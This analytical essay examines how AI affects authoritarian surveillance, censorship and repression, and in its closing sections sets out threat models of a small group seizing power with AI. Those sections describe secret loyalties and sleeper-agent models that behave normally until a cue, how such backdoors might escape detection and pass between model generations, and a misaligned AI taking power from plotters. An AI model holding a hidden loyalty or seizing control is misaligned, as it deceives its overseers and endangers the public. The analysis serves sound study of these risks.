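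Measuring the effect of surveillance on protests requires estimating how many there would have been without it. Beraja and colleagues do this by comparing places with similar weather but different amounts of surveillance technology. A national count of protests doesn't provide such a comparison.

The monitor is better evidence about which protests survive. In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36% of the protests it recorded, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. Homeowners mostly complained about property managers and developers. Protests like these rarely threaten the Communist Party's rule, and officials may prefer to tolerate some of them. The demonstrations against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 were more dangerous to the Party because people in many cities criticized the national leadership at the same time. They happened despite heavy surveillance and censorship, so the technology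 does not make nationwide protest impossible. It is much harder to tell from a single case whether it makes such protest rarer.

### Do dictatorships last longer because of technology?

According to Democracy Digest, *The Digital Dictators* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, *Foreign Affairs*, 2020) found that the typical dictatorship's time in power rose from about ten years between 1946 and 2000 to nearly 25 years since 2000. It also found that autocracies using digital repression faced a lower risk of protest than those that did not.

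Dictatorships were already lasting longer in 2005. Face recognition cannot explain that increase, because it became accurate enough for mass use only in the 2010s. The timing fits the spread of the internet better than the spread of AI.

The decline of military juntas since the Cold War could explain part of the increase, because juntas tend to be short-lived. If five juntas each last 5 years and five other dictatorships each last 40, the average is 22.5 years. Without the juntas, the average rises to 40 years, even though the other dictatorships are no more secure.

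The causation may also be reversed, since a long-lived government has more time and money to build a surveillance system. The figures are compatible with technology helping dictators survive, but also with several explanations in which it has very little effect.

### Six systems from Amsterdam to Xinjiang

Elected governments buy surveillance technology too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems from the original idea through procurement, testing and use. The researchers chose systems from different kinds of regime that demonstrably used AI and had enough public documentation in English. They drew on audits, procurement notices, investigative journalism and official statements, most of which they examined in July and August 2025.

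| System | Where and for what | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States: number-plate cameras for police, businesses and residents | Police often log vague reasons for searches, and private owners face weaker standards |
| Live face-recognition vans | United Kingdom: finding suspects in public places | A patchwork of recommendations leaves operators wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam: detecting welfare fraud | The city ended it after audits found bias |
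| Lavender | Israeli army: identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang: policing | Little is known about any safeguards |
| Sfera | Moscow: paying metro fares by face | Russia's 2022 biometric law exempts police and intelligence work |

The most common feature is that governments link databases they created for other purposes. Moscow presented Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but the system also drew on records from public services and passport databases. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters shortly before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place.

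Human review was often weak. Israel's army says its analysts verify that each Lavender target meets legal criteria, but journalists reported that some checked only whether the target was male. In the United States, anyone who searches number-plate data must record a purpose, but a vague entry is of little use to an auditor. Police can also get data informally from homeowners' associations and businesses, which own the data from their Flock cameras. This has allowed federal agencies to get around state limits on its use.

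Sania and colleagues found that similar features enable repression in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. They conclude that regime type alone is not enough to judge the risk, and that the risk doesn't depend on highly capable AI.

Their first conclusion needs care because the study looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work. Democracies would be expected to differ most in their restraints. Amsterdam's developers found that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship. Evaluators could test the system, and officials cited the results when they abandoned it. It is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. Xinjiang has no independent court or newspaper that could have forced such a decision. The study also cannot show how common these problems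 are, because it covers only six systems, all well documented and controversial. One of them, Lavender, is a weapon of war rather than a tool for policing a state's own citizens.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Demand from police in China has helped Chinese companies sell to other governments. Beraja and colleagues found that a face-recognition company that won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Exports were still uncommon, with 176 deals among the 7,837 companies in the data.

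Some of the buyers are not dictatorships. Carrozza and colleagues list Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia, along with Myanmar's junta, among the governments interested in such systems. Sellers also come from outside China. The list of foreign deals that Beraja and colleagues used includes an Israeli company's sale of investigative software to Brazil's federal police.

In an essay for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps would-be autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building neighbourhood committees, police stations and networks of informants before it added AI, which improved a system that already worked. Before AI, a government without that apparatus could never have watched its whole population, but it can now buy cameras, software and databases as a package. Once it connects them to a national ID system, a more democratic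 successor may find them hard to remove.

If the essay's claim is right, AI's largest effect so far is to make repression cheaper for governments that could not previously afford it. But if China's control rests on its human networks, a government that buys only the technology may get much less out of it. In the Chinese data, cameras alone had no measurable effect on unrest, and the police forces that combined them effectively with face recognition had plenty of staff to act on an alert. The essay gives no measurements of how repression changed in the countries that bought these systems, so its claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

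### Language models since 2025

Governments can use face recognition to find people and language models to read what they write. Older censorship software searches for banned words, and users get round it with puns, idioms and historical allusions. A language model can estimate what a whole sentence means. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts, which came with instructions for a language model to flag sensitive material about politics, social life and the military. One of the texts used the old saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which can refer to the followers of a fallen leader and contains no word that a keyword filter would block.

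AI could greatly reduce the labour that censorship requires. A censor who spends ten seconds on each post can read about 2,900 in an eight-hour day, so a million posts a day would require almost 350 censors. If a model reads them all and passes on the most suspicious 1%, four people can review the rest. These figures are only illustrative, but a reduction on this scale would help explain why governments that could once read the messages of a few thousand suspects might now try to read everyone's.

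OpenAI has found people trying to build such tools. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit code and write sales material for software that would search foreign social media for calls to protest and report them to Chinese authorities. That October it described a user who had asked for help with a proposal to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records and warn of their movements. The proposed system resembles Xinjiang's platform, but the user wanted ChatGPT to help plan it rather than run it.

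A chatbot's answers can also be censored. Xu and the political scientist Jennifer Pan asked models from several countries about Chinese politics, and found that those built in China refused to answer more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Omissions in a fluent answer are harder to notice than a page missing from a web search.

Most of this evidence concerns what people have planned or built, and reveals little about the results. OpenAI sees only the users of its own products, and a police force can run a downloadable Chinese model on its own computers without any company noticing. Protest posts on Douyin halved in 2026 after a government order to the platforms. Language models could produce such a drop, but the same regulator had achieved a similar one with a campaign at the start of 2024, when these models were far less capable.

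## Why do rulers who use AI still depend on people?

Xinjiang's platform could compile a list of suspects, but officials had to check the names and police had to make the arrests. There are four reasons to think rulers will still need such people even as the software improves. Somebody has to sort out the errors in predictions about who is dangerous. Frightened people reveal little that the software can learn from. Police can ignore an alert, and the machines need engineers.

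### False alarms and missed opponents

Software that scores people for political risk needs a threshold, a score above which the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that no threshold is safe for the ruler. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high one lets opponents organize unseen. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and expect it to persist however much the technology improves, largely because real opponents are so rare.

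Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10 million people organize protests, and a test identifies 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 organizers and 99,990 other people, so fewer than 1% of the about 101,000 people flagged are organizers.

The benefit of a stricter threshold depends on how well the scores separate organizers from other people. The table assumes both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The strong test is the one just described, and the weak test catches 90% of organizers if the police let it flag 10% of everyone else.

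| Innocent people flagged | Organizers caught, strong test | Organizers caught, weak test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (1 in 10) | 1,000 | 900 |
| 100,000 (1 in 100) | 990 | 594 |
| 10,000 (1 in 1,000) | 941 | 299 |
| 1,000 (1 in 10,000) | 825 | 124 |

If the police limit themselves to flagging 1,000 innocent people, the weak test misses 876 of the 1,000 organizers. The strong test misses 175, and 45% of the people it flags are organizers. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. They are right that the trade-off remains, but a better test lets the police catch far more organizers while flagging the same number of innocent people. Real systems that rely on clues as weak as Xinjiang's are probably worse than either test.

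The police can also raise the share of flags that are correct by searching a smaller group. If they start with 20,000 contacts of known activists, of whom 500 are organizers, the strong test at its original threshold gives 495 correct flags and only 195 false ones. This search misses the 500 organizers who have no link to a known activist. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already suspect and at sorting leads for human reviewers. Their argument is about searching millions of people without grounds for suspecting any particular person.

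Human review reduces the number of false arrests but takes time. If each investigator checks one name per working day, 400 investigators would need about a year to check the list of 101,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian think such bottlenecks cancel much of the speed that made automation attractive. But a large police state could check the list quickly. At the Stasi's staffing ratio, a country of 10 million would have about 56,000 secret police, who could finish in two days at the same rate. A ruler therefore needs staff to catch errors of this kind, but can still find the software useful.

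### Did false alarms end zero-Covid?

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's zero-Covid policy. A Health Code app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a red code could confine someone to their home. The app sometimes sent people into quarantine by mistake, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their deposits.

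That October, banners denouncing the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on a Beijing bridge. In November, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. The government lifted most restrictions on 7 December, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for this pattern, in which a government tightens control until it provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it.

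The example only partly supports their argument. The Health Code was supposed to measure the risk of infection, so its mistakes were not mistakes in identifying opponents. Officials set the red codes in Henan deliberately, so those were not mistakes. Lockdowns closed whole districts, and residents would have been just as angry if the app had been perfectly accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention economic and administrative strain, and the government's statements that the latest variant was milder. Either could have ended the policy without the protests.

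The protests show that surveillance designed to pick out individuals can be less effective when nearly everyone shares a grievance. But a single reversal during an epidemic is not enough to establish that AI-based repression regularly swings between extremes.

A ruler who doesn't care about innocent people may accept the errors. Stalin thought denunciations were worth having if 5% of them were right. By that standard, the strong test would be good enough at the 1-in-1,000 threshold, where almost 9% of the people flagged are organizers. In Xinjiang, officials cleared fewer than 2% of the people on one list.

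A list made up mostly of innocent people can still deter opposition. At its original threshold, the strong test flags 99% of organizers and 1% of everyone else, so someone thinking of organizing a protest has a strong reason not to. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false arrests create grievances and teach people that obedience doesn't protect them. That danger is serious for the ruler if the errors affect a third of the country, but much smaller if they affect 1%, especially when the victims belong to a minority that most people distrust.

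### What frightened people don't write

Even if a ruler tolerates false alarms, his software must learn from examples of opposition in order to recognize it. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Yang argues that repression removes these examples, because people who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language. The harsher the repression, the less the data reveals and the worse the AI performs, which Yang calls the authoritarian data problem. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4% of 523 respondents admitted to censoring themselves at least a little.

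Yang tested the argument in an experiment that the political scientist Henry Farrell describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). To approximate the software that censors use, he took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. He found that the model's accuracy fell as repression increased, and that the problem was worst during political crises, when a government most needs to remove dangerous posts quickly.

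Giving the model more posts from Weibo barely helped because a larger sample still leaves out the opinions people are afraid to post. Suppose, for example, that 20% of people oppose a policy but only 1% dare to write that they do. In a sample of 10,000 people, about 1% will openly oppose it, and in a sample of 10 million, almost exactly 1% will. The larger sample reduces random error but gets no closer to the 20%.

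Data from people who were less afraid did help. When Yang added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government could not censor, the model became significantly more accurate. Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that democracies thus supply valuable information to repressive AI.

Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, thinks foreign data has limited value to Chinese censors because people on Weibo use slang and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that censors have fewer examples of coded language to learn from.

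Language models are a more serious challenge to Yang's argument. They learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it written in countries where people can criticize governments freely, so they depend less on examples from the censored country. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that they could learn to identify political dissent from only a few samples. Farrell described the experiment in 2023, before there was much evidence of censors using language models.

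Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher who examined the leaked Chinese censorship dataset, told TechCrunch that a model trained on its instructions would make information control significantly more efficient and fine-grained. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that the Communist Party is already using language models to automate censorship. But in *Authoritarianism could poison AI* (2024), Yang argued that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve the problem.

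Both sides may be right, because a ruler has two uses for the data. If he wants to delete critical posts, a language model can probably do much of the work, although Law reports that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. If he wants to know what people privately think, no model can recover opinions that nobody has expressed. New protest symbols fall between these cases. Before the protests of 2022, censors had no reason to make their software block photographs of blank paper, but they could train it to do so once the first pictures had spread.

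Officials distort the data too. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to hide unrest when their superiors demand stability, and to exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reasons to overstate its accuracy. A ruler who sees the results on a neat dashboard may trust them more than he would trust the officials themselves.

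### Why seeing is not enforcing

Even when the software correctly identifies an opponent, someone has to act on the alert. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on coercion and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. The Stasi knew when and where Leipzig's protesters would meet, but the commanders at the scene decided not to use force.

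Suppose the police used to identify half of all protest organizers and acted on 60% of those cases, so they stopped 30% of organizers. With AI they identify 99% and stop 59%. Perfect identification would raise this only to 60%. If most officers hesitate during a crisis and the police act on just 10% of cases, they stop about 10% of organizers, fewer than they stopped without AI in normal times. Surveillance is therefore least useful to a ruler when his police are unwilling to act on it.

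After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke its dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women kept defying the code, and that in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. It still needed armed men despite the cameras, and it found enough who were willing to shoot. A ruler's dependence on people therefore protects the public only if some of those people refuse.

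Enforcement is also expensive. Law cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. He thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced these costs much. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber 2025) finds that surveillance in China still takes a lot of human effort, which the Party hopes to replace with drones and robots.

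One reply to Lian is that a government needs fewer arrests if surveillance frightens people into staying at home. An economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) suggests that autocracies may come to look less violent because they can deter unrest before it happens. The Chinese police departments that hired fewer officers after buying face recognition are consistent with this.

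Anastasopoulos and Lian call part of this effect a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People obey because they overestimate what the software can do, and they may stop obeying once they see it fail. The bluff also depends on enforcement, because people fear a camera only if they expect the police to come.

AI can also help a ruler watch his enforcers. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI reduces this protection by combining records about officials that were previously kept in separate systems, which lets leaders find and punish those they consider disloyal.

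China tried something similar against corruption with a system called Zero Trust. According to Gunitsky, it compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. He thinks it probably worked too well for the bureaucrats to tolerate.

False alarms are less of a problem for a system like this, because corrupt officials are much more common than protest organizers. If 10% of 100,000 officials take bribes (an invented figure), the strong test correctly flags 9,900 and wrongly flags 900, so more than nine in ten flags are right. Officials plotting against the ruler would be far rarer, so false alarms would again be a problem in looking for them.

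The rollback suggests that officials can resist surveillance while the government still needs them to run the country. It is weaker evidence that they could resist a national leader determined to keep the system. Such a leader would still need people to arrest the disloyal. He can use loyal officers to arrest a few disloyal ones, but if a whole garrison refuses an order, he has no one to make the arrests, even if he knows every officer's name.

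### Engineers and foreign suppliers

A ruler could avoid this difficulty by replacing subordinates with AI instead of watching them. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes how this would free the ruler from choosing between able subordinates and loyal ones. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its news anchors are not real people, and that they need no salary and cannot be arrested. They also cannot protest the way the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022, when she ran onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

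Some governments have much larger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates' prime minister gave the federal government two years to hand half of its operations to autonomous AI agents. These are still ambitions, and a share of "operations" is hard to interpret, because software that renews a million licences could account for a large share without replacing any of the soldiers or police who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

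Gunitsky and Schneier argue that automation makes a ruler depend on a smaller group, the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. The engineers' work is too technical for the ruler to judge, and they can influence which threats the software flags, which posts it suppresses and what information reaches the ruler. If they made a deal with a challenger, they could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail at the right moment. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that came to install and remove emperors.

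Russia's treatment of its IT workers suggests that governments know how hard such people are to replace. When many left after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin offered those who stayed subsidized mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their companies from taxes. IT workers got full waivers when Vladimir Putin ordered mobilization seven months later. According to Gunitsky, the concessions were this broad because a government cannot know in advance which engineers it will need and therefore has to keep them all.

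These concessions are good evidence that engineers can bargain for better treatment, but weaker evidence that they could remove a ruler. Banks, telephone networks and arms factories also need programmers, so Russia would have had reason to keep them even if it used no AI in repression. The engineers' main threat was to leave, which is different from helping a rival take power. Unlike soldiers, engineers who disable a ruler's surveillance still need someone with weapons to depose him.

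A small staff is also easier to watch and reward than an army. Paying 200 engineers $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, which a rich oil state could easily afford. But selectorate theory predicts that supporters are most loyal when the ruler can replace them from a large pool, and few people can run the most advanced systems. The ruler could set two teams to check each other's work, but if they disagreed, he would struggle to tell which was right.

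Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and have to rent it. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the UAE's flagship AI project, a giant data centre. Gunitsky notes that this gives Washington influence over the system. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models of Anthropic, another American company. Anthropic then shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

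Rulers have long hired foreigners to protect themselves from their own people. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Like foreign guards, a foreign AI company has few local allies to conspire with. But the company also has to obey the laws of its own country, whose government can cut off all its customers with a single order.

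A ruler can reduce this risk by downloading an open model, such as one from the Chinese companies DeepSeek or Alibaba, and running it on his own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. But he still depends on his own engineers and on imported chips. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Russia and North Korea pay a premium to import chips through semi-legal schemes.

### What self-maintaining AI and robots would change

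The argument that rulers depend on engineers would weaken most if AI could maintain and retrain itself. Gunitsky assumes that it won't be able to for the foreseeable future, although a prominent AI researcher he spoke to was convinced that it soon would. A ruler with such a system would still have to trust the people who designed it, but he would no longer have to keep them content. He would depend on foreign chips for longer, because AI that maintains itself still can't manufacture chips. He could stockpile them, but he would need his own factories and supplies of materials to become fully independent.

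Lian's argument about enforcement would weaken if machines could patrol streets, arrest people and use weapons. Software alone would not weaken it, because someone would still have to act on even a perfect list of opponents. Davidson and colleagues examine how a small group could take power using AI instead of human supporters.

False alarms and poor data would remain problems. A robot acting on a faulty score would detain the same innocent people an officer would, and people would be at least as careful about what they write if they feared a robot as if they feared an officer. More capable AI could reduce both problems by interviewing suspects or combining more kinds of evidence, but it could not eliminate them as long as some people manage to hide what they think.

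However, these problems would matter less to a ruler whose machines reliably obeyed him. False arrests are dangerous to a ruler who depends on people because angry citizens may protest and his police may refuse to stop them. Ignorance of public opinion is dangerous because an uprising may catch him unprepared and make his soldiers hesitate.

To stop depending on people, a ruler would need both software that maintains itself and robots that can replace police. Without the robots, he would still need police, who can refuse orders. If the robots needed human technicians, those technicians could disable them.

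## Could more capable AI let a small group take power without supporters?

Self-maintaining software and robot police could also help someone who is not yet in power. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues described how one person or a small group might use such AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They assume AI whose skills include designing weapons, planning strategy, running a government, persuading people, hacking, and operating robots that can replace soldiers. As of late 2026, no AI can do all of this.

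### From premises to conclusion

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Taking and keeping power requires the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do these people's work.
3. A few people could control that AI, either because it obeys them or because nobody else has anything as capable.
4. Therefore, a few people could take power and keep it without winning anyone's support.

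The history of coups supports the first premise well, but the other two are forecasts.

The second premise requires AI to replace people, not just help them. Davidson stressed this in a July 2025 interview with Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. A president whose officers use AI to plan operations still depends on those officers, so he gains independence late and fairly suddenly, when machines can do a whole job without them. If software does 95% of an army's work but people must do the other 5% before the army can attack, those people can still prevent an attack.

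Machines would also change how a coup unfolds. Officers hesitate until they know which side their colleagues will join, and robots built to obey one commander would remove that delay. Davidson told AXRP that controlling a tenth of the machines might be enough for a plotter if the rest had instructions to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

The same machines would help the new ruler stay in power. A general strike can bring down a government because the economy stops when workers stay home, but AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could then replace even the allies who had helped him and might otherwise overthrow him.

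The argument applies whether or not researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If they solve it, a developer can align AI with one person's wishes. If they fail without noticing, a coup might still succeed, although the AI might later take power from the people who staged it. Davidson and colleagues think plotters would be much less likely to rely on AI that was obviously misaligned.

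### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An AI system has singular loyalty if it is openly designed to put the orders of one person or small group above the law. A US president could demand this without admitting to planning a coup. As commander-in-chief he already gives orders to soldiers, and he could say that robots belong in the same chain of command. But American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and can refuse an illegal order, while engineers have to decide in advance whether a robot will obey one. Davidson thinks a robot army that put the president's orders above the law would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids one.

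Good rules for such robots are hard to write. The robots would be useless in a war if they refused every order of doubtful legality, but they would protect nobody from illegal orders if they took their commander's word for what is legal. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each accuse the other of breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a war, or the threat of one, would push a government to deploy robots before anyone had settled these questions.

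Total obedience could also harm the ruler. Davidson agreed with his July 2025 interviewer that the most extreme form of loyal AI would endorse whatever the dictator had said last. The ruler would then still have to trade loyalty against competence, even after replacing human subordinates with AI. A more sensible ruler would ask for AI that was loyal but willing to contradict him.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official users. It matters most for the heads of AI companies, who have no lawful claim to command an army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a particular cue makes them misbehave. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover, but they expect it to become more sophisticated and harder to detect once AI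 does most AI research. A chief executive could then have a secret loyalty built into an AI system without any human colleague seeing the work. Each generation of AI could build the same loyalty into the next, and an army could eventually buy a system that has it.

A plotter who built a secret loyalty into AI models would face several obstacles. Someone might develop a better test years later and detect the loyalty in a stored copy of a model. Training records could also expose it. In an auditing experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams that could inspect a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Armies also use many specialized systems, and Davidson concedes that making all of them secretly loyal to the same plotter might be impossible.

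A chief executive who has taught an AI to deceive everyone else also has to trust that it isn't deceiving him. Davidson replies that the company could check its AI with sophisticated tests that the AI was never trained to pass. A cautious executive might still hesitate, since even a 5% chance of handing the country to the AI is a large risk for someone who already has a comfortable life.

A few people have exclusive access to AI capabilities when nobody able to oppose them has the same capabilities. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might be able to run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker, if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. They base this on a forecast that the company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second, and on estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. That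 range is too wide for planning, but even a million tireless AI experts would greatly help a group trying to seize power.

How exclusive that access would be depends on how quickly competitors catch up. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing the most advanced models grows about 2.5-fold each year, which drives out smaller companies. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so followers can soon match the leader's earlier performance. Automated AI research could widen the leader's advantage. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after full automation. In that case, a rival four months behind would be about three years behind in capability.

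Each kind of control makes the others easier to obtain. A chief executive whose AI research systems openly obey him can order them to build secret loyalty into the next model. A president with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it how to get loyal systems past a reluctant legislature. AI with a secret loyalty could do its best work for the person it secretly serves and give everyone else poor or misleading advice, which amounts to exclusive access. A country that fails to prevent one kind of control is therefore more likely to face all three.

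### How plotters might use such AI

Davidson and colleagues distinguish coups that use automated weapons from more familiar kinds. Once an army has deployed enough autonomous weapons, a plotter might gain control of them through a command structure that favours him, through secret loyalties built into their software, or by hacking. A plotter with exclusive access to advanced AI might instead build his own force in automated factories. Davidson admits that this second route relies on much bolder claims about what superintelligent AI could achieve.

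AI could also help with older methods. If most officers consulted the same compromised AI adviser, plotters could use it to tell them all at once that a coup had already succeeded, as plotters have long done with captured radio stations. An elected leader could replace officials at an electoral commission with obedient software. He could also use AI to enforce existing laws selectively against his opponents, because governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full.

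None of this is necessary for a takeover, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that older methods have long been enough. The evidence is much better for their claim that AI would make familiar takeovers easier, which requires only moderate improvements in AI. Davidson thinks today's systems could already worsen democratic backsliding through surveillance and control of what people see online. Their other claim, that a few people could take power with almost no supporters, requires machines that can replace most of an army's and a government's staff.

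### Has AI begun to replace soldiers and officials?

As of late 2026, AI is much closer to replacing programmers and hackers than soldiers. Earlier that year, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks and could find and exploit software flaws on its own. A small group with such a model can attempt attacks that used to require a skilled team. But hacking can give the group control of an army only if the army's weapons can fight without people.

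Robots are further behind. Davidson and colleagues say that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every physical task. They also cite an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to own and run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

Political skill is harder to measure. In August 2025 Davidson was impressed by a University of Zurich experiment in which AI-written comments were unusually persuasive on Reddit. The researchers broke the forum's rules by having AI pose as human, and they are unlikely to publish the experiment. Davidson expected AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because developers can check a proof or a program automatically but have no quick way to tell whether a political plan was good.

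Weaker machines might be enough for a plotter who already had some legitimacy. Davidson thinks a coup with limited drones would probably fail on its own, because the regular army would soon retake control, but that it might succeed if the sitting president supported it and pressed the army not to intervene.

The United States is reorganizing its forces around unmanned weapons. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as an effort to combine and improve military drone operations. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), with the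 same rank as the commands that direct American operations in whole regions of the world. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the proposed command.

These steps are good evidence that the Pentagon wants more unmanned weapons soon, but the argument depends on how well such weapons can operate without people, and the steps are only weak evidence of that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The term might cover a drone that steers itself towards a target that a soldier has chosen, or a robot that chooses its own targets, but only the robot replaces the soldier's judgment. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that armies designed their AI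 systems purely to follow instructions and held human operators responsible for obeying the law.

The use of AI in civilian government is still mostly at the planning stage, as in Russia and the United Arab Emirates. To show why officials are hard to replace, Davidson cites the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration used to cut the US federal workforce in 2025. The cuts met resistance, and the government still had to function. AI that could do the dismissed officials' jobs would have made the cuts much easier to carry out.

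*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known reason to expect replacement to take decades. It distinguishes the invention of a capability from its adoption throughout society. Organizations have to change their procedures, skills and rules to use a new technology well, and they move especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after the first generating stations opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. By the same reasoning, an army would not hand its weapons to AI as soon as a laboratory showed that AI could operate them.

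Davidson and colleagues reply that armies may accept risks that a hospital or bank would not, because they fear falling behind their rivals. They add that a plotter doesn't need the whole army to automate, since a few battalions have often been enough for a coup.

The Pentagon's rush to organize its drone forces supports the point about rivalry, but buying drones quickly doesn't mean trusting them to fight without human crews. Generals also fear weapons that malfunction or that an enemy could hack. The objection is therefore much stronger against forecasts of a robot army within a few years than against the possibility of one eventually. Slow diffusion would give legislatures time to write rules for military AI, but they might not use it. Replacing human staff a few at a time might provoke as little resistance as removing the legal limits on a leader's power one law at a time.

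### Would opponents have equally good AI?

If everyone had the same AI, a plotter's opponents could use it to stop him. No company has a monopoly so far. In late 2026, several American companies are competing to build the best model, and Chinese models that anyone can download are only months behind. At the current pace of progress, a lead of a few months is unlikely to let one group overpower a state, though it might if AI research became fully automated.

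Some AI capabilities have already been limited to a few organizations for a time. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos to its own staff and selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. This gave defenders a head start, but it also let one company decide which defenders got it. By November 2026 Anthropic was offering the public a version of a later Mythos model with strong safeguards, and organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for a less restricted one.

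Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup, and he gives two explanations. A manufacturer would need soldiers to use its weapons, and the army trains soldiers to respect the law. Governments also buy from several manufacturers, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company might not need to collude with others. If there were several strong competitors, as there are now, collusion would still be necessary.

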